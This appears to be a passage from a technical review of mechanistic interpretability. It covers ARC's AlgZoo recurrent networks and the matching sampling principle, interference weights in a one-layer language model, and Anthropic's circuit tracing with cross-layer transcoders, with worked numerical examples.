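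He had not calculated the surprise, but he strongly suspected that the argument exceeded its budget, which he put at roughly the number of parameters in the model. The method uses several tables with up to 4,096 entries each, any of which might be surprising. So an explanation can predict a network's accuracy well and still fall short of full understanding because it relies on too many separate facts.

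### Ten parameters

In January 2026, amid a dispute over whether full understanding is worth pursuing, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of much smaller test cases. These are networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

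AlgZoo contains some transformers, but the case study that comes with it is about recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which are not transformers and have no attention. An RNN reads its input one number at a time. It keeps a short list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and updates it with the same weights at every step:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

x is the number the network has just read. After the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden state into one logit per position. Each step is much like a feed-forward part, so a network that reads ten numbers resembles a stack of ten feed-forward parts with shared weights. The case study is evidence about how hard it is to follow a sequence of nonlinear steps, and it has no direct bearing on attention.

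The task is to find the position of the second-largest number in the sequence. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so there is no finite list of inputs to check.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | Best hand-built network | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | "More-or-less" fully understood |
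| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not fully understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and ARC's hand-built network finds it with two neurons. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. The first neuron keeps positive inputs and the second keeps negative ones with the sign flipped, so after the first step the state is (3, 0). At the next step, each neuron takes the new input in the same way, subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. The first neuron becomes ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and the second ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The first neuron is now active, which happens only if the later number is larger, and it makes the network output position 0. If the numbers arrive as 5 and 3, the second neuron is active instead and the output is position 1.

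The trained network has the same general form with less tidy weights. To analyse it, ARC first rescaled the two neurons so that their input weights became exactly 1 and −1, which changes nothing about what the network computes. Since the network has only ReLUs and no constant terms, the difference between its two logits is a linear function of the inputs within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In every region it has the form

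difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with both coefficients positive. The sign of the difference determines the answer. In four of the regions, one coefficient is larger than the other in the direction that makes the answer right every time. The line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should flip, runs through the other two regions. There the coefficients need to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

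This small mismatch causes all the errors. It tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle has 2π radians, so the network should be wrong on about one input in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

The surprise of the explanation comes from the facts that ARC had to look up in the weights:

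- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits);
- which coefficient is larger in each of four regions (4 bits);
- the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each because 2¹¹ = 2,048 (22 bits).

The total is 40 bits. Rescaling the neurons and deducing the six regions add no bits, since those steps would work for any weights that passed the checks. Almost no surprise remains afterwards, because the calculation gives nearly the exact accuracy.

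Whether 40 bits is few enough depends on how much optimisation training applied, which ARC does not measure. ARC argues that 40 is plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in the two regions where they matter. The weights set an upper limit of 160 bits if each takes 16, and the explanation is well below it. The objection about reference classes also applies here, because a near-equality should count as 11 bits only if every ratio of the coefficients was about equally likely beforehand.

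The explanation is also complete only with respect to accuracy. ARC did not need to know exactly where the boundaries between the regions are, so its 40 bits do not determine how confident the network is on a given pair of numbers. A full description of what the network computes would also have to include its confidence.

### Thirty-two parameters, and then 432

ARC calls its analysis of the smallest network "brute force" because the analysis goes through every linear region. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a longer network, the facts to look up would soon take more bits than the weights, so the explanation would fail by its own standard.

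The 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers, is already deep enough for this to matter. ARC reduced the work by finding approximate symmetries, so that one calculation could cover several regions. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and require different amounts of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one.

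For the 432-parameter network, going through the regions is hopeless, and ARC turned to the more usual method of looking for features. It began with neurons 2 and 4, which have strong connections to each other and hardly any from the rest. Between them they keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. On the sequence 2, 5, 3, the pair goes through the values (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0). The sums are 2, 5 and 5, the running maximum. (If every number so far is negative, the sum is zero.)

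Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 holds the same difference but leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-newest. After 2, 5, 3, neuron 7 is 5 − 3 = 2. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so its maximum is 3 and its value is 3 − 3 = 0. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Since the two neurons' values differ here, 5 is the largest number and 3 is the second-largest.

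ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. By the standards of much interpretability research, this would be a success, because the researchers found meaningful neurons, checked their interpretation against the weights, and showed that the algorithm works. ARC still considers the trained network unexplained, for several reasons.

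The five neurons were easy to read because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons, or 726 weights in this architecture, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of those 22. The trained network must be using a more efficient or more approximate method. The readings of the five neurons are also approximations, and their errors grow for neurons that depend on several others. ARC had no way to account for these errors.

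Above all, none of this gives an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The hand-built network's accuracy of 99 per cent can't serve as one, because it is 3.7 percentage points too high. Estimating the accuracy by running the trained network on 33 random inputs would give about the same expected error.

### Matching random sampling

ARC's more lenient test requires the error of a mechanistic estimate to be no larger, on average, than the error from random sampling with the same amount of computation. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is the variance of a single result divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. The typical error is therefore √(0.045/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, with 1,000 runs, and about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000.

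An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so the comparison has to be averaged over many networks. The proper way to get them is to train the network repeatedly from different random seeds. A method that takes less compute is to add enough noise to a trained network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, then check the estimates for the noisy copies.

On this test, sampling is easy to beat for the 10-parameter network. A handful of operations gave the network's accuracy to within one part in 13,000, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched sampling. For the 432-parameter network, and for most of the larger ones in AlgZoo, ARC would consider a match "a major research breakthrough", and it has issued this as a public challenge.

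Sampling is crude but hard to beat because its error doesn't depend on how complicated the network is, whereas any complication a deduction leaves out adds to its error. But understanding a network can make rare failures much easier to estimate. Suppose a network fails only when three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single failure. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs, then multiply the results. ARC is interested in the test because of failures like this, which are too rare to observe but could be catastrophic.

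*Competing with sampling* turns the test into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that takes the weights and a piece of advice, and matches sampling on both computation and squared error. The advice is the explanation, and its length can be at most a constant times the number of weights.

As first stated, the conjecture allowed the advice to contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to use a single piece of advice to answer a large family of questions about the same network, chosen at random. A further version requires that finding the advice take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor. Without that requirement, the principle would guarantee that a good explanation exists, but not that anyone could find it.

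ARC's argument for the conjecture is that large discrepancies have reasons. If a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49 per cent, the gap is too large for chance and some structure must explain it. Several gates might reuse the same input. Or only ten of the inputs might matter, with the circuit outputting 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the advice should list the ten inputs, and the estimator can run through the combinations itself. The argument is intuitively persuasive, but it assumes that the reason will always be short enough to state and quick enough to use, which is what the conjecture claims.

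The test also relaxes two demands that researchers usually make of an explanation of a layer. The advice can be as long as the network, so it doesn't have to compress the weights. It also doesn't have to be readable by people. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, and wants an algorithm that can use the explanation for them. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

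The conjecture also uses the word "mechanistic", which still has no clear definition, according to one of ARC's researchers, writing for himself in 2026. His working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sample inputs, for example, a mechanistic estimate can't be based on the assumption that they are correlated in general. This rule excludes much of the ordinary evidence in interpretability, where researchers collect activations on a sample and fit a pattern to them.

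### Replies to the challenge, and later results

Two readers of the AlgZoo post worked on the 432-parameter network. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their input from the hidden state is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance overall and about 95 per cent on some subsets of inputs. The reader described this as far from a complete explanation. It was only partly clear how the network's weights produce the pattern, most of the other neurons remained unexamined, and the formula doesn't show how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

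The other reader, Martin Keane, tried to describe the whole network. He sorted its neurons into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and a few special cases. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation could not leave any part out. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the output matrix converts the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

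Keane also found that the network became 100 per cent accurate when he set every input except the two largest to zero, so all its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. This helps to explain why describing the main algorithm isn't enough for ARC's purposes. Someone with a correct account of how the network handles the two largest numbers can still predict an accuracy of 100 per cent. Predicting the actual figure of 95.3 per cent also requires knowing how the smaller numbers disturb the calculation.

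ARC responded by asking whether Keane could turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. To do that, he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour, as he had so far. He replied that he was getting close. He had worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large input, and this sequence was fairly stable. With the sequence fixed, every ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so the remaining steps combine into a single matrix that linear methods can analyse. But each arrangement of the two largest numbers needs its own matrix, and ten positions allow 90 arrangements. Keane was unsure whether he had followed the brief, and neither reader's posted analysis includes an estimate of the accuracy.

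Nobody appears to have published a solution since. The nearest result, from ARC itself, is for a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that beats sampling at estimating a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The networks have several feed-forward layers with random, untrained weights.

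Their method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from one layer to the next, without running the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, its average output is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The next layer adds up many such outputs with known weights, so its averages and covariances can be calculated by arithmetic. In a wide network these sums are nearly normal, and the method corrects for the difference using higher-order cumulants, which are all zero for an exactly normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants reduces the error but takes more computation.

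Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network of width n and fixed depth, the method can reach a small enough target error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that deduction can compete with sampling, which was not at all obvious beforehand.

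The method is not much help with the 432-parameter network, which is narrow, recurrent and trained. It relies on sums over many neurons being nearly normal, and this network has only 16. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feed-forward ones, because reusing the same weights at every step makes accidental structure far more likely. Training is another obstacle, because in a two-layer network with a trained second layer, the high-order cumulants that the method drops may be the largest. ARC reported substantial progress on that case in 2025 with a different method, but no full solution.

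ARC has since started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on these estimates, also for random feed-forward networks. For trained networks, the estimator also needs a description of the structure that training added. The ARC researcher who discussed the meaning of "mechanistic" writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one it does would be "a huge red flag".

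## A one-layer language model written out as direct connections

Most of the networks that researchers have tried to explain in full perform a single artificial task. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of the AI company Anthropic study a one-layer transformer that predicts ordinary text and code. They wanted to read the network's weights like a computer program. They also estimated how many connections such a reading needs, which makes their work the most direct test yet of whether a description of a whole layer can be shorter than the layer.

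The model's stream has 256 numbers, and its layer has four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, which together have 786,432 weights. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The embedding and output matrices each hold 256 numbers per token, which adds about 2.1 million weights, for a total of about 2.9 million. The researchers left out normalisation and bias terms so that they could write each path through the model as a fixed product of matrices. They trained it on about 98 million tokens and stopped while the loss was still falling. On held-out text the loss is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log counterpart of a bit), compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing.

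### Six tables of connections

Gross and colleagues read the largest-number model by multiplying its matrices together into tables. Turner and colleagues did the same for a model that also has a feed-forward part. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for that part, then calculated a virtual weight for every pair of units that a path connects. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions a token can occupy, and the outputs are the 4,096 logits.

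| Family of virtual weights | What one weight describes | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | Direct effect of an input on an output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features | Direct effect of an input on a feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | Effect of a feature on an output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Query-key | How much one input raises a head's attention to another | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
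| Inputs to logits through attention | What an input adds to an output when a head attends to it | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Inputs to features through attention | What an input adds to a feature when a head attends to it | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Total | | | 331,350,016 |

The total is about 115 times the size of the original model. This counts all 2.9 million of the model's weights, rather than only the layer's 786,432, because the tables include the effects of the embedding and the output matrix.

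The expansion contains very little new information, since anyone can compute all 331 million numbers from the original weights and the transcoder's 2.1 million. Its advantage is that most virtual weights connect two recognisable things, such as a token and a possible next token, while entries in the original matrices do not. It can lead to a short account only if nearly all the virtual weights can be dropped. To match the original's 2.9 million, a researcher could keep just 0.87 per cent of them.

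### A large weight that does nothing useful

When the model is reading the word ACETYLCHOLINE and reaches the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Turner and colleagues split this prediction into the contributions of the direct path, the attention part and the feed-forward part. The direct path adds most to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the feed-forward part to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

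The direct path combines the effects of the token "IN" and its position. The token's largest virtual weight is to the output "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. A reader who judged by the size of the weight alone would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to complete "IN" with "utions".

Such weights arise because the stream has only 256 dimensions. The 4,096 virtual weights from "IN" to the outputs all depend on the 256 numbers in that token's embedding, so training cannot set them independently. An adjustment that raises the scores of "E" and "T" after "IN" also shifts the scores of many other tokens. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Better features would not remove them, because features also have to pass through the 256 dimensions.

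Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had already produced interference weights in artificial networks where they knew which connections the task required. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, they trained two copies of a network that squeezed 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random seeds. The required weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections, required weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size threshold cannot separate them.

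Olah and colleagues considered defining interference either as the difference between each trained weight and the ideal weight it approximates, or by a weight's effect on the loss. Nobody knows the ideal weights in a language model, so Turner and colleagues use the effect on the loss.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

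effectiveness(w) = ½ × average over the data of Var_p(a)

The list a contains the amount that the weight adds to each logit. Its variance is taken across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability p that the model gives it. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight that leads to a single logit, the formula becomes

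effectiveness(w) = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the target token. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, while another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2. When their sources are active, their effectiveness is about 0.000002 and 0.02 nats. The smaller weight is therefore 10,000 times as effective, because it acts on a token that has a real chance of coming next.

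Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a researcher removes the weight, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight to a single logit, the change at one position is

change in loss = log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is the correct next token

and without the final sw if it is not. Removing the weight of 0.5 in the example raises the loss by 0.42 when its target comes next and lowers it by 0.08 otherwise. The weight is therefore helpful if its target comes next more than about 16 per cent of the time. Because "utions" never comes next after "IN", removing that weight can only lower the loss.

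Query-key weights are more complicated because the softmax redistributes attention. If a head gives half its attention to one token, and a weight adds 1 to that token's score, removing the weight reduces the token's share to 27 per cent and multiplies all the other shares by 1.46. The output changes only if that token's contribution differs from the average of what the head collects. The effectiveness formula for this family accounts for the redistribution, but it treats repeated appearances of a token as independent and leaves out some interactions between features.

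Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens of text. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that do not lead directly to a logit. Measuring it reliably also requires a lot of text, since most weights lower the loss at some positions and raise it at others. They therefore measured it only for chosen examples and random samples.

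### What the scores pick out

When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first, "E" came second, and the others near the top were also upper-case continuations. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones. Effectiveness is also far more concentrated than size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

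The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters. But a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves harmful weights mixed with helpful ones near the top.

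A sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include many highly effective ones, showed the same pattern in all six families. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle range, some weights helped and others harmed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and the top one in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness is therefore a good guide to the most important connections, but it is unreliable for the millions in the middle range.

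Another feature shows that even a correct list of important weights can be hard to read. It is active mainly on the line breaks in blocks of declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel at every position (a line fitted to one against the other has a slope of −0.993). Together they supply at most about 30 per cent of the input the feature needs to become active, so the direct weights alone exaggerate how much it depends on a token's position.

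The weights with the highest effectiveness led to a better explanation. Attention gathers evidence that the text is code, from tokens such as "public" and ");", and would activate the feature on line breaks and other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens then keep the feature off except at line breaks. This explanation seems convincing, but the researchers reached it by comparing several families of weights. Ayonrinde and colleagues want an explanation whose parts a reader can understand one at a time. The position weights do not meet that standard because each path is misleading on its own.

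### How many weights the account needs

To see how many connections the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. They also used a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate what share of the weights would keep 90 per cent and 99 per cent of the sum of all positive helpfulness values.

| Share kept | Weights kept | Multiple of the original model | Evidence | Result |
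|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | Tested model | Loss up by 0.00015 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | Tested model | Loss up by 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | Tested model | Loss up by 0.070 nats |
| 13.6% | 45 million | 16 | Estimate from the sample | Keeps 99% of summed helpfulness |
| 2.43% | 8.1 million | 2.8 | Estimate from the sample | Keeps 90% of summed helpfulness |
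| 1% | 3.3 million | 1.1 | Tested model | Severe loss of performance |

Most of the 331 million weights matter very little. Removing 70 per cent of them lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent on geometric average, and removing 85 per cent lowers it by about 7 per cent. But the tested models that still perform well have 17 to 63 times as many weights as the original, and the one about the same size as the original performs badly.

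The estimates look better, but nobody has built a model with those 8.1 or 45 million weights and measured its loss. To choose them, someone would have to know how helpful each of the 331 million weights is. The 2.43 per cent figure also depends on only about 189 of the 7,765 sampled weights. A sample of one weight in 43,000 will miss most of any small group of exceptionally helpful weights, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the researchers measured each weight's helpfulness with all the others in place, and removing 323 million at once may do more damage than the separate effects suggest.

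A rough calculation shows that summed helpfulness may not predict loss accurately. Scaled up from the sample, the helpful weights add up to about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones to about 0.5. If the effects simply added, dropping a tenth of the helpful total would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, and dropping all the harmful weights would offset most of that increase. But the net total, about 5.7 nats, is more than the 4.94 nats by which the whole model beats uniform guessing. Either the sample is unrepresentative or the effects overlap, and either would make the estimated shares less reliable.

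Even if the lower estimate is right, the account would be longer than the model. At 16 bits per weight, the original takes about 46 million bits. Specifying which 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights to keep would take about 55 million bits, unless their positions followed some rule, and the values of those 8.1 million weights would take another 129 million. Turner and colleagues argue that an account with twice as many weights as the original could still be progress if each weight were easy to interpret. That is a reasonable case for readability, but accepting it means no longer requiring the account to be shorter than the model. Reading all 8.1 million weights at one per second would also take about three months without a break.

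Turner and colleagues suspect that no better way of scoring the weights would help much. Of the sampled weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, and tens of per cent remained when they counted only those whose confidence interval excluded zero. However, many of these effects are tiny, and the gap between the 15 per cent in a tested model and the estimated 2.43 per cent means that a better choice of weights may be possible.

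Scoring each weight separately may also miss the best set to keep together. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a network's components by repeatedly removing many at once and adjusting the ranking to preserve the output. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, their approach outperformed every method they compared it with, including those that score components from gradients or one at a time. This weakens the claim that better scores have little to offer, but the benchmark covers narrow tasks, so the result does not show that the approach would shrink an account of a whole layer.

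### Whether interference belongs in the account

A pruned model may predict text better than the original because some of the removed weights were harmful. It would then be a less faithful description of the original, which does raise the score of "utions" after "IN". Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the account. Olah and colleagues think someone who wants to know whether a model has the aims its developers intended can probably ignore interference, but they say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. If so, an account that leaves out interference could not predict such failures.

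The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. An earlier Anthropic method adjusted each virtual weight according to how strongly the features at its two ends are active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that the adjusted values can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset, so the method is not reliably based on weights alone. The same objection applies to effectiveness and helpfulness, because both are averages over a body of text. Turner and colleagues report that effectiveness gives results quite similar to the earlier scores.

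The weight from "IN" to "utions" has little effect on ordinary text because the other paths lower the score of "utions". On an unusual input, those paths might not lower it, and the weight could then change the prediction. A pruned account, which lists only the connections that matter on the training data, therefore covers many more inputs than an explanation of a single prompt, but it does not hold for arbitrary inputs.

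### Is the choice of units to blame?

Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of weights to the basis, the set of units they measure connections between. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million connections. Adding two units, "ends a word" and "begins a word", reduces this to 2,001, with 1,000 connections into the first unit, one between the two units and 1,000 out of the second.

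This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because a researcher whose account is too long can always hope for a better basis. Turner and colleagues say that in a better basis, the vast majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small helpful set. To show that the resulting account is short enough, a researcher would also have to count whatever defines the new units, such as the 2,000 connections in the example. They would then have to rebuild the model from the remaining weights and show that its loss stays close to 3.38. The original matrices are already small enough, since they connect everything through just 256 directions, but those directions have no recognisable meaning.

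A better transcoder would not be enough. About 210 million of the virtual weights, or 63 per cent, connect tokens, positions and logits without involving any feature, and keeping 1.4 per cent of those would use the entire budget of 2.9 million. Using the 1,024 neurons instead of the features would still have given a total of 240 million. Features may also be less of an improvement on neurons than they appear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features in a larger model are really single neurons, although some combine several neurons with mixed meanings into one clear concept, such as the word "red".

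The attention heads are a bigger problem, accounting for 273 million virtual weights, or 82 per cent of the total. Turner and colleagues used the heads as they were, although they think all four probably do several jobs each. If a head does one job in code and another in prose, both jobs use the same query-key table, and a weight's average effectiveness is taken over both. Splitting the head into separate jobs would add tables, though each might have far fewer important entries. Even then, a query-key weight alone would not determine how much attention a token receives.

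The feed-forward part also has an unexplained remainder. Before pruning, the virtual weight model matches the original exactly, but only because the researchers add the transcoder's error back at every token. This correction is an error node of the kind that Sharkey and colleagues reject, and the researchers neither assign it to any virtual weight nor score it. Computing it on new text requires running the original feed-forward part, with all its 524,288 weights, so the account still includes a component it was supposed to explain. Some of the transcoder's features also still respond to several unrelated things.

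There may also be no short account. Much of what a one-layer language model learns may be separate facts about which tokens tend to follow which others, and the best description could then be a long table, as ARC accepts for memorised facts. Turner and colleagues have shown that their own basis does not give a short account, but not whether another basis would. Other researchers are splitting the parameters themselves into components to find different units, or training models from the start to have mostly zero weights.

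## Larger language models: replacing layer parts with sparse features

Turner and colleagues had to score 331 million connections for a single-layer model. Larger models have far more, so researchers usually trace only the connections that mattered on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model.

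### Replacing the feed-forward parts

An ordinary transcoder stands in for the feed-forward part of one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer l is

ŷ_l = W_(1→l) a_1 + W_(2→l) a_2 + … + W_(l→l) a_l

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_(k→l) holds what they write at layer l.

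One feature in a cross-layer transcoder can stand for a signal that the original model repeats over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features at layer 1. The shorter account is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. Ordinary transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer transcoder hides.

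The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on each token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

These transcoders are much longer than the feed-forward parts they describe. Seventeen of the 18 layers have a feed-forward part, so if the features are spread evenly across them, each feature has one vector for reading and an average of nine for writing. Ten million features then need about 100 million vectors. If the stream has d dimensions, each original feed-forward part has the usual 4d neurons with two vectors each, which makes 8d vectors per layer and 136d in all. The two would be equally long only if d were more than 700,000, which is far larger than in any ordinary language model.

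The strictest test is to replace all the feed-forward outputs with their reconstructions and run the model. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model still gave the same most likely next token on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The other half of the predictions changed even though the attention parts were still the original ones, because an error in an early layer also alters the input to every later layer.

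### Making the copy exact

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, defines the error as the true feed-forward output minus the reconstruction (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The corrected copy reproduces every activation and output exactly for that prompt, however bad the transcoder is.

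The benefit of fixing these values is that features now affect each other linearly. The input to feature t, before its activation threshold, is a plain sum:

input to t = Σ a_s · w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature, and w_(s→t) is its effect on t through the stream and the fixed attention. Error terms and token embeddings contribute in the same way. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that with transcoders this linearity is exact for a given input. Each term becomes an edge in a diagram called an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens to the predicted token.

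On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the size of the sum and its last digit. One group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features place the sum near 92, and the two paths together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the explanation is good but not exact.

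### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of one node on another along all possible paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Write I(n) for the influence of node n on the output, with I = 1 for the output itself. Then

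replacement score = Σ I(e), over the token embeddings e

completeness score = Σ I(t) · (1 − err(t)) / Σ I(t), over the features and the output t

where err(t) is the share of t's input that comes from errors. Every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error, because neither has inputs of its own. The replacement score is the share that ends at a token. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step.

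Here is a graph small enough to work by hand, with one token and two features:

| Node | Input from features or the token | Input from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +6 from feature A, −2 from feature B | +2 | 1 |
| Feature A | +3 from the token | +1 | 0.6 |
| Feature B | +1 from the token | +1 | 0.2 |

The sizes of the output's inputs add up to 10, so A has an influence of 0.6, B has 0.2 and the error has 0.2. Three quarters of A's input and half of B's come from the token. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.75.

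For a prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. The large gap in replacement scores may come mainly from path length, because errors compound with each step. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If each step preserves a fraction equal to the completeness score, paths of those lengths would preserve about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7), close to the reported replacement scores. The cross-layer transcoder would then owe most of its advantage to skipping steps, which is also where it departs from the original model.

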